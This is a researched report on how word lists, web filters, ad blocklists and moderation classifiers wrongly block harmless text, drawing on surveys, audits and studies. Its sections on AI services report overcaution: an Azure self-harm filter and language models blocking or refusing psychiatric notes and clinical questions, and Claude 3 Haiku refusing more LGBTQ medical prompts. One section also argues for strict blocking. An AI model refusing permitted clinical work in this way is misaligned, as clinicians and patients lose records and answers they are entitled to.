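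Pornography was not among the ten most-blocked categories in any of the 13 districts. Games and social media appeared far more often. The districts together logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month, but that total includes every blocked advertisement or image on a page, so it is a poor measure of how often students failed to reach something useful.

In Missouri's Rockwood school district, the web filter ContentKeeper blocked almost 50 sites serving LGBTQ people under its "human sexuality" category. None of them hosted pornographic images. One was The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among young LGBTQ people. Rockwood unblocked it for high school students after a request, but left it blocked for younger students.

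Another vendor, Securly, has a category called "sexual content", which it defines as sites about sexual health and LGBTQ advocacy that contain no pornography. An administrator who saw only the name could easily block it by mistake. Seattle's schools use Securly but do not block that category, so a district that looks into a vendor's questionable grouping can keep it from affecting students.

### What students and teachers report

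The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, surveyed students, teachers and parents between June and August 2024 for *Out of Step* (2025). Among those who said their school used a filter, 71% of students and 68% of teachers said it had blocked students from content they needed for an assignment. *Out of Step* also reports that 46% of students said a filter had got in the way of an assignment at least three times in the past school year.

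Those figures cover every subject. On health, The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* reports that about half of teachers said schools block information on reproductive health. CDT had asked them a slightly different question, whether such content was more likely to be blocked. The answers are therefore opinions about what filters do, and a teacher may have formed one from a single incident.

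None of these percentages is a false positive rate, because a student whose filter wrongly blocks one page in 10,000 could truthfully give the same answer as one whose filter wrongly blocks one in ten. The surveys do show that wrongful blocks are a common experience, which the logs from a few districts could not establish. These are also the newest figures on filtering in CDT's series, since its next report, *Hand in Hand* by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), covers student monitoring but has no chapter on filtering.

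In a CDT survey, 62% of students said they had gotten around the filter. One student in Fort Worth, Texas, looked up blocked pages on her phone and typed notes into her school computer for a presentation on health care disparities and access to abortion. Students can do this only if they have another device and a connection. In an earlier CDT survey, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said filters could make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50% in schools with less poverty. If poorer students also have fewer ways around the filter, the same block affects their schoolwork more.

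### Clinical notes in AI services

Doctors have run into similar problems with AI services. In November 2025 a developer asked for help on Microsoft's question-and-answer site with software that turns doctors' dictation into medical records. It worked well for other doctors, but when the company extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists, the AI service kept blocking their notes. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, gives examples such as "no self-injury intentions" and a note that the patient had denied suicidal thoughts when the doctor asked. The company had already relaxed the filters as far as it could and asked Microsoft for an exemption, but saw no change.

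A moderator on Microsoft's external staff replied that the filters are deliberately cautious about self-harm and can't on their own distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. She said Microsoft could grant narrow exceptions to services that verify their clinicians and document their safeguards. In the meantime, she suggested that clinicians review each note and send the model only the parts they had approved or redacted. But psychiatric records must include the phrases that caused the blocks, so a summary of a redacted note could leave out the patient's risk of suicide.

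This is one user's report, and it doesn't establish what blocked the notes. The moderator explained how the filters behave in general but did not examine the company's requests. The cause could have been a word list, a classifier or a refusal by the language model itself.

*The Average Patient* (2026) reports how often a filter blocked similar text. To test whether simulated patients resemble real ones, its researchers had 17 language models fill in questionnaires as psychiatric patients, and some of the models also answered an interviewer's questions. The researchers also recorded what their cloud platform's self-harm filter blocked. They do not name the platform in that part of the paper, but elsewhere they say they ran Llama 3.3, the only model whose interview answers the filter removed, on Microsoft's Azure.

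| Text | Blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts in the main experiments | 75 of 27,785 | 0.27% |
| Mild depression, with a warning not to exaggerate (each of five OpenAI models) | 13 or 14 of 50 | 26–28% |
| Eating disorder questionnaire (each OpenAI model) | 53 to 58 of 450 | 12–13% |
| Llama's answers about suicidal thoughts, when told only how severe its depression was | not given | 78.8% |

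The overall block rate was low, at 0.27%, but the blocks were concentrated in a few kinds of text. Oddly, the filter blocked more than a quarter of one version of the depression questionnaire for mild depression but never blocked the questionnaire for severe depression. On the eating disorder questionnaire, by contrast, it blocked more of the severe versions, up to about 20%.

The 50 prompts for mild depression contained the same questions in different orders, yet the filter blocked some and passed others. A plain word list would have treated them all alike, because reordering the questions doesn't change which words are present. The filter was therefore almost certainly a classifier. If Müller's company had the same filter, deleting a word from a list would not have unblocked its notes.

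The filter still seems to have reacted strongly to particular wording. The researchers tested eight sentences in which a patient denies having suicidal thoughts. The filter blocked all four that repeated the question's words about being better off dead or hurting oneself, and passed all four that mentioned neither. The test was small, but the pattern matches Müller's complaint that the service blocked notes recording a denial. A clinician reading the filtered interviews could not have told whether a patient had said yes or no, so the researchers gave up measuring suicidal thoughts in Llama's interviews.

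All this text came from simulated patients, so the rates may differ for real notes. The rates also depend on the product. The filter removed no interview answers from the other six models that played patients, and Google's platform blocked none of the questionnaires given to Gemini models.

*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports two kinds of failure in a system for answering clinical questions, each affecting a small fraction of cases. In 11 cases, a content filter made the service return nothing, without explanation, and trying again usually worked. In eight other cases, all involving sensitive clinical content, the language model declined to answer, and follow-up prompts asking it to correct its output did not solve the problem. A hospital's software could automatically repeat a request after an empty response, but a persistent refusal needs a different model or a person.

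Refusals may also affect some patients more than others. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (2025) found that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused three of 21 medical prompts that mentioned an LGBTQ identity and none of 17 that did not. This is weak evidence of a disparate effect, because if three refusals were distributed at random among the 38 prompts, all three would be for prompts that mentioned an LGBTQ identity about 16% of the time.

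### The case for blocking self-harm terms strictly

The best argument for a strict filter is that its two kinds of mistake have very different costs. A wrongly blocked note wastes a doctor's time, while a harmful answer to a suicidal person could contribute to a death. Let *p* be the probability that a text is dangerous, *H* the harm of letting a dangerous text through, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less harm on average when

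*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the service should block any text with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, even though nearly all its blocks could then be wrongful.

More lenient filters do miss a lot of harmful content. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on medical questions. The tool blocked almost no harmless questions but caught only 46% of the harmful ones, many of which disguised their purpose. A company running a public chatbot usually can't check whether someone asking about overdoses is a nurse or a person in crisis, so it has good reason to be cautious with both.

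The argument is much weaker for Müller's company, whose users are all licensed clinicians. Their dictated notes are very unlikely to be dangerous, and a missing suicide assessment can itself put a patient at risk, so *C* is high. The argument is also weak for the student who searched for "suicide prevention". Someone who types those words may be in danger and looking for help, and a block withholds that help from people the filter is supposed to protect.

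A service can also look for signs of a crisis without blocking anything. Maass and colleagues, who are otherwise highly critical of GoGuardian, found that its self-harm alerts were more accurate than its alerts for explicit content, because people in crisis often use specific, unmistakable phrases. In one Florida district, most of about two dozen alerts followed searches that were plainly about suicide. The mistakes included an alert about a student who looked up the crossword clue "Western necktie", for which the site suggested "noose". The researchers also warn that a student who gets an unexpected call from a counsellor may not search for a helpline again. GoGuardian publishes no data on what happens to students after an alert.

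Specialised classifiers can make few mistakes in tests. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter built by the health technology company Verily wrongly flagged seven of 1,800 messages and missed nine crises. The messages came from Verily's own dataset, and about half described a crisis. If only one message in 100 did, the same error rates would make about 44% of the filter's alerts false. That may be acceptable if an alert only adds a helpline number to the reply, since people who don't need it can ignore it. If the service blocked every flagged message instead, nearly half the people it cut off would not be in a crisis, and the rest would get no answer during one.

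## What do hidden lists cost publishers and video makers?

Companies use advertising blocklists to keep their ads off pages that contain certain words. Anyone can still read the page, unlike one blocked by a school filter, but the publisher earns less from it and often doesn't learn which word was responsible.

### How an advertising blocklist works

Companies buy much of their online advertising through automated auctions that close in milliseconds, so they never see most of the pages where their ads appear. They rely on *verification firms*, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), to classify the pages. *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026) describes two points at which a page can fail this check. Before the auction, the buying software can look up the page's rating and decline to bid. After the company buys the space, code attached to the ad can check the page and stop the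 ad from appearing.

The word list can come from the advertiser, its agency or a verification firm, according to an article on the website of UM, an advertising agency. An advertiser that wrote the list it uses can read every entry. The publisher is a third party, like the author of a page that a school filter blocks, and may see none of the list.

Some publishers see the lists because they apply them for advertisers. The Financial Times lets buyers send their own keywords, according to CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019). Vice Media saw enough of them to announce in 2019 that it would stop honouring 25 entries, including "Muslim", "transgender" and "interracial", according to MediaPost's *Vice Media Group Calls For Reform Of Advertising Keyword 'Blocklists'*. When a verification firm does the blocking, a publisher may notice only that a campaign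 is falling short. Kelly Facer, an executive at a publisher of military news, told CHEQ that finding the cause was "just a guessing game" until someone chose to disclose it.

The matching rules vary too. DoubleVerify checks keywords against a page's web address, not its text. In CHEQ's examples, a keyword anywhere in the article is enough to flag it, so a guide to Disney+ is flagged for mentioning the film *Attack of the Clones*.

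### Why advertisers want them

In 2017 The Times of London reported that ads from large brands were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. This embarrassed the brands, whose money was also going to the people who made the videos. More than 250 advertisers suspended their spending, by the paper's count.

Advertisers also avoid pages that they don't consider harmful. In 2020 MTV asked a publisher to keep certain ads away from stories that mentioned "George Floyd", "Black Lives Matter", "racism" or "policing". An MTV spokeswoman said the list was probably for a comedy show, *Revenge Prank*, and that the channel did not want to seem insensitive by promoting it next to serious news (Media Confidential, 2020). False positives are harder to define in advertising than elsewhere because an advertiser can have a good reason, as MTV did, to avoid a harmless story.

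No publisher is entitled to a particular company's advertising, but it becomes a problem when many companies block the same words without being able to say why. Christopher Kenna runs Brand Advance, a network that sells advertising on minority publishers' sites. He accepts that brands should choose where they appear, but told Digiday in *‘Time to put their money where their mouth is’* that blanket blocking "is not a brand taking a stand, it's just lazy".

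The lists also give advertisers less protection than they pay for. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* describes a multinational brand whose ads appeared on pornographic pages even though it was paying for keyword blocking and two other kinds of checks.

### The Markup's test of Google Ads

Google keeps its own list that limits what advertisers can search for. In Google Ads, a company can enter a word or phrase and get suggestions of YouTube videos and channels to advertise on. In November 2020, reporters at The Markup tested which terms Google rejected, and published the results in April 2021.

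The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* began with 175 terms from four advocacy groups: Color of Change, MediaJustice, Mijente and Muslim Advocates. The reporters removed names, obscure terms and words with many other uses, then sent each of the remaining 62 through the undocumented interface behind the advertising site. Google responded differently to a blocked term than to a meaningless string of letters, so the reporters could tell a block from a search that found nothing.

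Google blocked 17 of the 62 terms and partly blocked three more, or 32%. The terms were hand-picked, so this percentage applies to The Markup's list, not to racial justice vocabulary in general. The comparisons with similar phrases are more informative.

| Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | White lives matter, all lives matter, blue lives matter |
| Black power | White power |
| Muslim fashion | Christian fashion, Jewish fashion, Buddhist fashion |
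| Muslim parenting | Christian parenting |

Google blocked every term on the list that included "Muslim", but allowed the anti-Muslim phrases "White sharia" and "civilization jihad". It also allowed "Black girls matter" and "Black trans lives matter", which suggests that somebody added entries piecemeal rather than following a settled policy against the subject.

Google's matching was just as uneven. Deleting the spaces, as in "blacklivesmatter", got around the block for 13 of 17 phrases. But Google blocked any search containing the letters "sex", even inside a longer word, the same substring matching that led filters to block "Scunthorpe".

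A companion test, The Markup's *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers*, covered 86 terms related to hate. Google had blocked fewer than a third of them.

### What Google changed

Google reacted to both sets of findings by blocking more terms. While the reporters were still interviewing outside experts, it began to block "fashion" and "parenting" in combination with all four religions. This treated the religions equally, but advertisers who wanted to reach Muslim parents still couldn't use the search term, and now those who wanted to reach Christian parents couldn't either.

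After the reporters contacted the company, it blocked "White lives matter", "White power" and nearly all the other hate terms they had listed. It also blocked 32 more of the 62 racial and social justice terms, including "civil rights", "Black excellence" and "Black in tech", bringing the total blocked to 52 (83.9%). "Black hair" and "hijab fashion" were among the ten that still worked. The company also closed the loophole for phrases without spaces.

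The new blocks returned the same response as a search with no results. Anyone with the November data could see that "civil rights" had stopped returning videos, but a researcher who tried a new term could no longer tell whether Google had blocked it or had found nothing. The Markup wrote that Google had "shielded itself from future scrutiny".

Google spokesperson Christopher Lawton did not dispute the findings and confirmed that the company blocks some terms. He said the hate terms should never have been searchable, but declined to answer questions about the racial justice terms.

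The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* points to a possible reason in Google's published policies, which bar advertisers from using "identity and belief" to target ads. Google says it worries that somebody could use such categories to stigmatise people. That is reasonable, because a hostile advertiser could search for "Muslim parenting" to put abusive ads in front of Muslim families. The policy would also explain why Google blocked terms from both sides after the reporters called, but not why "Christian parenting" had been available. Lawton would not say whether anyone had ever misused the terms on the list.

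The block also applied to advertisers that supported Black Lives Matter. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, had publicly backed the movement for years and wanted to reach people interested in it. Its US digital marketing manager said the block "handcuffs us". The affected videos included news reports, fundraisers and some videos that criticised the movement.

Color of Change wrote to Google and YouTube executives on April 19, 2021, asking for an independent audit of Google's effect on racial equity, and later started a public petition. Google replied that it welcomed the group's feedback but did not say whether it would agree to an audit, according to The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google*.

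### Blocked searches, lost ads and demonetisation

The Markup did not measure how much money video makers lost, and blocking a search term does not by itself remove ads from a video. People often confuse this kind of blocking with two other practices.

| Practice | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked ad search | Google | Advertisers can't use the term to find videos, but ads may still reach them by other routes |
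| Advertising blocklist | An advertiser, agency or verification firm | Some companies' ads stay off the page, and others may buy the space |
| Demonetisation | YouTube | YouTube stops a video or channel from running ads |

The reporters saw the difference when they tried to run ads on far-right videos that Google had suggested for the search "Whitegenocide". Google Ads described the campaign as "eligible", but no ads ran in three days. Lawton explained that YouTube had already demonetised the videos. Advertisers could therefore find videos on which they could not advertise.

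The people who run three YouTube channels tested demonetisation by uploading thousands of videos, and found that YouTube demonetised those with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Google denied having a list of LGBTQ words that triggers demonetisation. The finding and the denial could both be true, because a classifier could produce the same pattern without a list.

### How much money do publishers lose?

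Most figures on keyword blocking come from publishers who lose money by it or from companies that sell an alternative. The most widely quoted is CHEQ's estimate that US news publishers lost $2.8 billion to it in 2019. CHEQ, which sold a rival verification service, commissioned the study and carried it out with the University of Baltimore's business school.

CHEQ describes the calculation as the share of safe articles that keywords wrongly block (57%), times the share of news content that is safe (40%), times the share of ads subject to keyword lists (80%), times US spending on digital news advertising:

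0.57 × 0.40 × 0.80 × $12 billion ≈ $2.2 billion

That is $600 million less than the published figure. Leaving out the 80% gives about $2.7 billion, and doing the same for Japan gives $98 million, exactly the loss CHEQ reports there. The study may therefore have skipped its last step.

Even $2.2 billion is probably too high, because the formula assumes that a blocked article earns nothing. In 41NBC's *Ad blacklists cost LGBTQ news sites revenue, study says*, CHEQ's chief strategy officer, Daniel Avital, said that when large advertisers don't bid, smaller ones buy the space for less. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) still repeated the estimate without mentioning who had funded it.

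CHEQ also found that keyword lists would block 73% of the neutral or positive articles at each of two LGBTQ news sites, PinkNews in Britain and The Advocate in the United States. Words such as "lesbian" and "same sex" caused many of the blocks. The rate for news in general was 57%, which is 16 percentage points lower. The sports site Bleacher Report had a rate of 67%, partly because basketball reports use the word "shoot".

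Lists that block more than half of all safe news hurt nearly every publisher. LGBTQ sites have a further problem because they can't avoid the blocked words that describe their own readers. Avital said the founders of Gay Star News told him that falling advertising revenue was one of the main reasons the site shut down in 2019.

Vice Media analysed its revenue after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and found that articles about Floyd and the protests earned 57% less than its other news, Vice's Marsha Cooke said in a radio interview carried by WFAE (2020). (CHEQ's figure is also 57%, by coincidence.) Cooke blamed blocklists, to which advertisers had added "Black people" as well as "George Floyd" and "Minneapolis". Her comparison can't separate the effect of blocking those words from advertisers' general dislike of news about violence.

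The other figures come from interviews with half a dozen executives at Black-owned publishers, in Digiday's *Black-owned publishers say they still suffer from discriminatory keyword blocklists, miscategorized content*. They said that advertisers at times blocked between 15% and 37% of their traffic. These are the executives' own estimates, and Digiday had no matching figures for other publishers. The examples are more informative:

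- An article about a Black fashion shoot failed on the words "Black" and "shoot".
- Lists included "dope", "killer" and "slay", which are compliments in Black slang.
- Lifestyle sites with "bomb" in their domain names, where it means "excellent", lost ads across the whole site.
- One client of the media company Revolt had blocked the word "revolt", and it took Revolt nearly a week to get its own name off the list.

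The slow corrections cost publishers money because advertising campaigns run for a limited time. A drug company blocked one of the "bomb" sites, and the publisher's team didn't notice until the campaign was half over. The campaign underperformed, and the client did not renew.

Jeff Stevenson of Revolt said that when he asked verification firms which of his pages they were blocking and why, they rarely told him. DoubleVerify's marketing chief disagreed, saying that publishers can use the same dashboard as advertisers and tools that show why a buyer avoided a page. He also said that a slang word does not determine how the company's systems classify a whole page.

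Some pages were blocked because their whole site had been misclassified, a problem that removing words from a blocklist would not fix. Group Black, which sells advertising for Black-owned publishers, worked with DoubleVerify to have pages rated individually instead of by site. This opened up nearly 15% more of its advertising space and almost eliminated blocks caused by misclassified sites.

### Keyword blocking in 2025 and 2026

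Publishers were still complaining in June 2025. CNN International had tracked nearly 8,000 blocked keywords on its sites that year, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, and Newsweek regularly saw up to half of its ad space blocked. Dev Pragad, Newsweek's chief executive, said that flagged space sells for 30% less, which would cost a company with $100 million in revenue $30 million. The loss would be that large only if all the company's space were flagged, and about $15 million if half were.

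AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* describes a test by IAS and Reuters. They checked Reuters pages that IAS's own classifier had rated suitable for ads against a typical keyword list. The list would have blocked 54% of the news pages and 4.27% of the lifestyle pages. The blocked lifestyle pages were popular and accounted for 13.5% of that section's ads. The test did not involve real campaigns, and IAS had an interest in the result because it would prefer customers to use its classifier.

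IAS also said that keywords alone block just 0.25% of the ads it handles. That is compatible with the 54% figure, which describes what would happen to Reuters news if an advertiser used such a list. The 0.25% covers all kinds of sites, includes ads from companies that use no list, and excludes ads that another tool would have blocked anyway. The share could still be large for a news site, and Phil Andraos of Reuters said that most advertisers seem to use extensive lists.

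Old entries cause much of the problem, as they do on other word lists. Andraos said advertisers who blocked "Paris" after the 2019 Notre-Dame fire ended up avoiding coverage of the 2024 Olympics. In 2020 a British publisher told Digiday that "black", "LGBTQ" and "Muslim" were often on lists because somebody had added them five years earlier.

Verification firms have started to discourage keyword blocking. DoubleVerify said in 2025 that it aimed to limit it to pages the firm had not yet classified, and it now prompts advertisers to review their lists. IAS offers publishers a tool that shows how buyers block their content. Alessandro de Zanche, a media consultant, doubted that DoubleVerify had needed so long to act, but he also blamed publishers for selling space in open auctions alongside millions of low-quality sites, where advertisers have good reason to filter.

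Google now lets advertisers avoid whole subjects. In October 2026 it dropped the "sensitive categories" from its ad-buying tool, Display & Video 360, leaving three tiers and ten themes (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops DV360 sensitive categories, leaving 3 tiers and 10 themes*). The themes include news, politics, religion and health (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining content themes*). Themes don't depend on single words, so advertisers who use them shouldn't end up avoiding a film review because it mentions an "attack". But an advertiser who excludes health will avoid a cancer charity's video however carefully the charity words it.

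### US action on exclusion lists

US regulators have acted against some advertising lists, though mainly out of concern for political viewpoints. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, approved the advertising group Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of a rival, IPG, on conditions in the FTC's *Decision and Order*. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 on common brand safety standards that targeted "misinformation". All three agreed to court orders. Havas settled in June, the last of the six largest groups to do so, according to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026). Omnicom and WPP admitted no wrongdoing.

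The orders for Omnicom and WPP bar the agencies from steering clients' US advertising with lists that sort publishers by political viewpoint, adherence to outside journalistic standards, or commitment to diversity, including diverse ownership. An advertiser can still have any such list if it expressly asks for one. MediaPost's *FTC Prohibits Omnicom/IPG From Using Political/Ideological POV In Media Buys* quotes the FTC as saying this prevents coordination while "preserving individual advertisers' ability to choose where their ads are placed".

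The orders probably do little for the publishers that keyword lists hurt most. An agency that blocked the word "lesbian" for every client might well comply, because the orders concern lists that distinguish between publishers, and "lesbian" is not a viewpoint. The rule on diverse ownership could hurt Black-owned publishers, because an agency can no longer favour them on its own initiative. Kenna told VideoWeek (2021) that entries such as "lesbian" and "black man" would not survive a discrimination case, but the FTC's cases rest on competition law, so they don't test that claim.

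One condition bars Omnicom from offering one client's exclusion list to another. This may help indirectly, because it should slow the copying of old entries between publisher lists. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP, bans such sharing only for lists based on viewpoint, journalistic standards or diversity.

Public Knowledge, a US group that campaigns on technology policy, objects that the Omnicom order pushes the work of writing lists onto advertisers. Its policy counsel, Elise Phillips, also argued in MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025) that the order draws the government into deciding which outlets deserve advertising. Omnicom must report to the FTC how many times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested on political grounds. An advertiser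 may hesitate to request a lawful list if a regulator will count it. The order does not require Omnicom to give those counts to the publishers.

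## Do classifiers and language models avoid the problem?

Classifiers and language models avoid only part of the problem, though people often answer complaints about word lists by saying that better technology is replacing them. These systems process the whole text, so they have a chance of distinguishing a cancer leaflet from pornography, or a friend's joke from a threat. In some tests they make far fewer mistakes than a list does. But they also repeat many of a list's mistakes, because a model can learn from its training examples that certain words are bad.

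### How a classifier learns its own list

Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. The simplest kind gives each word a weight and adds the weights together:

score = *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Here *b* is a starting value, and the service flags the text if the score passes a threshold. A blocklist is an extreme case of the same formula. Each entry has a weight large enough to pass the threshold alone, and every other word has a weight of zero.

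A classifier's weights depend on which training texts each word appears in. Suppose that half of those texts are hateful, but 85% of the ones containing "gay" are. Under a standard method called naive Bayes, the word multiplies the odds that a text is hateful by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. A sentence that would otherwise be rated 20% likely to be hateful is then rated 59% likely, and a service with a threshold of 50% flags it. The service will flag many harmless sentences containing "gay" even though nobody decided to block the word.

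The 85% comes from real data in HateXplain, a research collection of labelled posts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain containing a neutral name for a minority group were labelled "hate speech". People who attack a group usually name it, and a collection assembled to study abuse may have few ordinary sentences about the same group.

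Most current classifiers are neural networks, which can also learn how words affect each other. They can learn that a slur is friendly in some sentences, but they need examples. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) cite a result from HateCheck, a 2021 set of short test sentences. Four classifiers, two of them commercial, handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but were right on only about 18% to 40% of friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of cheerful swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

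The weight a classifier gives a word can also lower a text's score. Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful texts get past commercial services. An ordinary word list doesn't make this mistake, because a listed word still matches whatever other words appear with it.

### African American English in the training data

Sabadin and colleagues describe two 2019 studies that found a bias against AAE in hate speech data. Sap and colleagues showed that in widely used datasets, people had labelled tweets with features of AAE as toxic more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or came from someone who identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a bias against AAE in every one.

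Some of the bias came from the annotators. They were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect. In a 2022 follow-up, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

A classifier is in one respect worse than a word list, because it can penalize grammar as well as words. It can learn that the habitual "be" often appears in texts labelled offensive, and raise the score of a sentence with no rude word in it.

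### Five commercial services

Researchers trained the 2019 classifiers themselves, so those results don't show how commercial products behave. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial products with more than five million queries from four datasets of hateful and harmless text. The table gives some of the results. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments, HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hate, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written hate without open insults.

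| Service | Harmless HateXplain posts flagged | Harmless Civil Comments flagged | Hateful ToxiGen texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 7.5% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61.2% | 20.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41.1% | 17.1% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 3.3% | 75.4% |

The ToxiGen figure for OpenAI's service is probably a mistake. Half the texts were hateful, so the paper's accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply that the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

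Perspective's error rates vary widely between datasets. It wrongly flagged only 3.3% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments, but its maker, Jigsaw, also published that dataset. It wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts in HateXplain and missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen. A vendor that reported only the Civil Comments figure would make the tool look much more accurate to deployers than it was on the other two datasets.

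Some of the texts counted as harmless may have been hateful. Two of the researchers read 928 of the false positives and sorted them by likely cause. They judged between 2% and 13% to be hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Even excluding both groups, most of the flags look wrong. In 6% of Perspective's cases and 27% of Microsoft's, the cause seemed to be a group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence. Other flagged texts were factual descriptions, replies opposing hate, or reclaimed slurs.

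Hartmann and colleagues then tested the names directly by replacing a word for a minority with one for the corresponding majority in tens of thousands of sentences and comparing the scores. Only that word changed, so any consistent difference must come from it. Words for LGBTQ people raised the score on every service. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to push many borderline sentences over a threshold. Words for Latino people, by contrast, often scored lower than words for white people, which may leave Latino users less protected from abuse.

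The differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because a hateful sentence already scores close to the maximum and a group's name can add little. The extra weight therefore mainly affects people who write harmless sentences.

These tests ran between March and August 2024, and the services have changed since. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another product. OpenAI still runs a moderation service but now uses a newer model. Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not document their version updates, so it is hard to know how far the 2024 results still apply.

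Perspective's influence will outlast the service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) identified 241 research papers about or using Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter AI training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Perspective's errors could spread into other systems this way, much as Shutterstock's choices spread through C4.

### Studies that rank the same services differently

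Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured wrongful flags by comparing each group with the whole dataset:

suppression for a group = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means that a service flags harmless texts about the group twice as often as harmless texts in general. For services that return only scores, the researchers compared median scores instead. They ran more than 570,000 texts, from tweets to film and television episode summaries, through services from Anthropic, Google, Jigsaw and OpenAI, and Meta's Llama Guard. Texts about seven of the nine groups, all except Christians and straight people, were more likely to be wrongly suppressed than other texts.

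The seven groups included white people and men as well as minorities. On tweets and comments, the worst ratio for OpenAI's flags was 2.19, for texts about non-Christian religions, and the worst for Llama Guard was 2.33, for texts about white people. So a classifier may react to any mention of identity. Still, minorities generally fared worse than the corresponding majority on this material, except on race.

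The highest ratio, 6.44, was for texts about men on OpenAI's service, and it deserves little weight. It comes from the longer texts, such as film summaries, that the researchers chose to represent writing with AI. Of the 988 texts about men in that material, 567 came from a dataset that the researchers sorted by searching for listed words, and the list for men included "prick" and "motherfucker". A text in that dataset could count as about men because it contained a swear word, which is also a likely reason for a service to flag it.

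*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested Perspective and services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, and ranked OpenAI's as the least fair and Google's as the fairest. Hartmann and colleagues had found almost the reverse, with OpenAI's service the least affected by swapped words and Google's the most prone to false positives.

The two studies measured different things. One of Achara and Chhabra's main measures was *demographic parity*, which compares the share of comments flagged for each group, whether or not the comments were harmful. A service that flagged every comment would score perfectly. Google's service flagged a larger share than the others, which may be why it looked fair. A deployer who chose it for that reason could block a lot of harmless text from everyone.

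Sexual orientation produced the largest gaps on all four services in Achara and Chhabra's tests, and the most consistent bias in the word-swapping tests. Words for sexual orientation also had the strongest connection with removal from C4, so trained models share this weakness with at least one well-known word list.

### Language models and slurs in kind sentences

Large language models learn from far more text than ordinary classifiers do, including many friendly and scholarly uses of slurs. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested whether the models use that knowledge. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and ran them through seven systems: four general language models, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective.

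Most of the sentences were hateful, but nearly 380,000 were neutral or positive, and some of these praised a group while calling it by a slur. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while the other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

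It isn't obvious which systems were right, because the test sentences had no author, and praise that contains a slur may be an insult only when it comes from an outsider. Still, the result shows that a deployer who changes vendors may unintentionally change the rule on slurs.

The systems also disagreed about hateful sentences. Mistral's service gave statements about "woke people" an average score of 0.943, and OpenAI's gave the same statements 0.417. Each company scales its scores differently, so part of that gap may mean nothing, and a comparison within one system is more informative. When "Christians" replaced "woke people" and the rest of the wording stayed the same, OpenAI's average almost doubled to 0.814. A company may reasonably protect religion more than political opinion, but the score depended heavily on which group was named.

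### A word list and newer models on the same sentences

Sabadin and colleagues tested a word list and four trained models on sentences from HateCheck and its versions in other languages. Three of the models were *guard models*, language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. The harmless sentences were deliberately hard to classify and included replies to hate, friendly swearing and, in English, reclaimed slurs. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

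| System | Harmless English sentences flagged | Hateful English sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| HurtLex, a word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| An open toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

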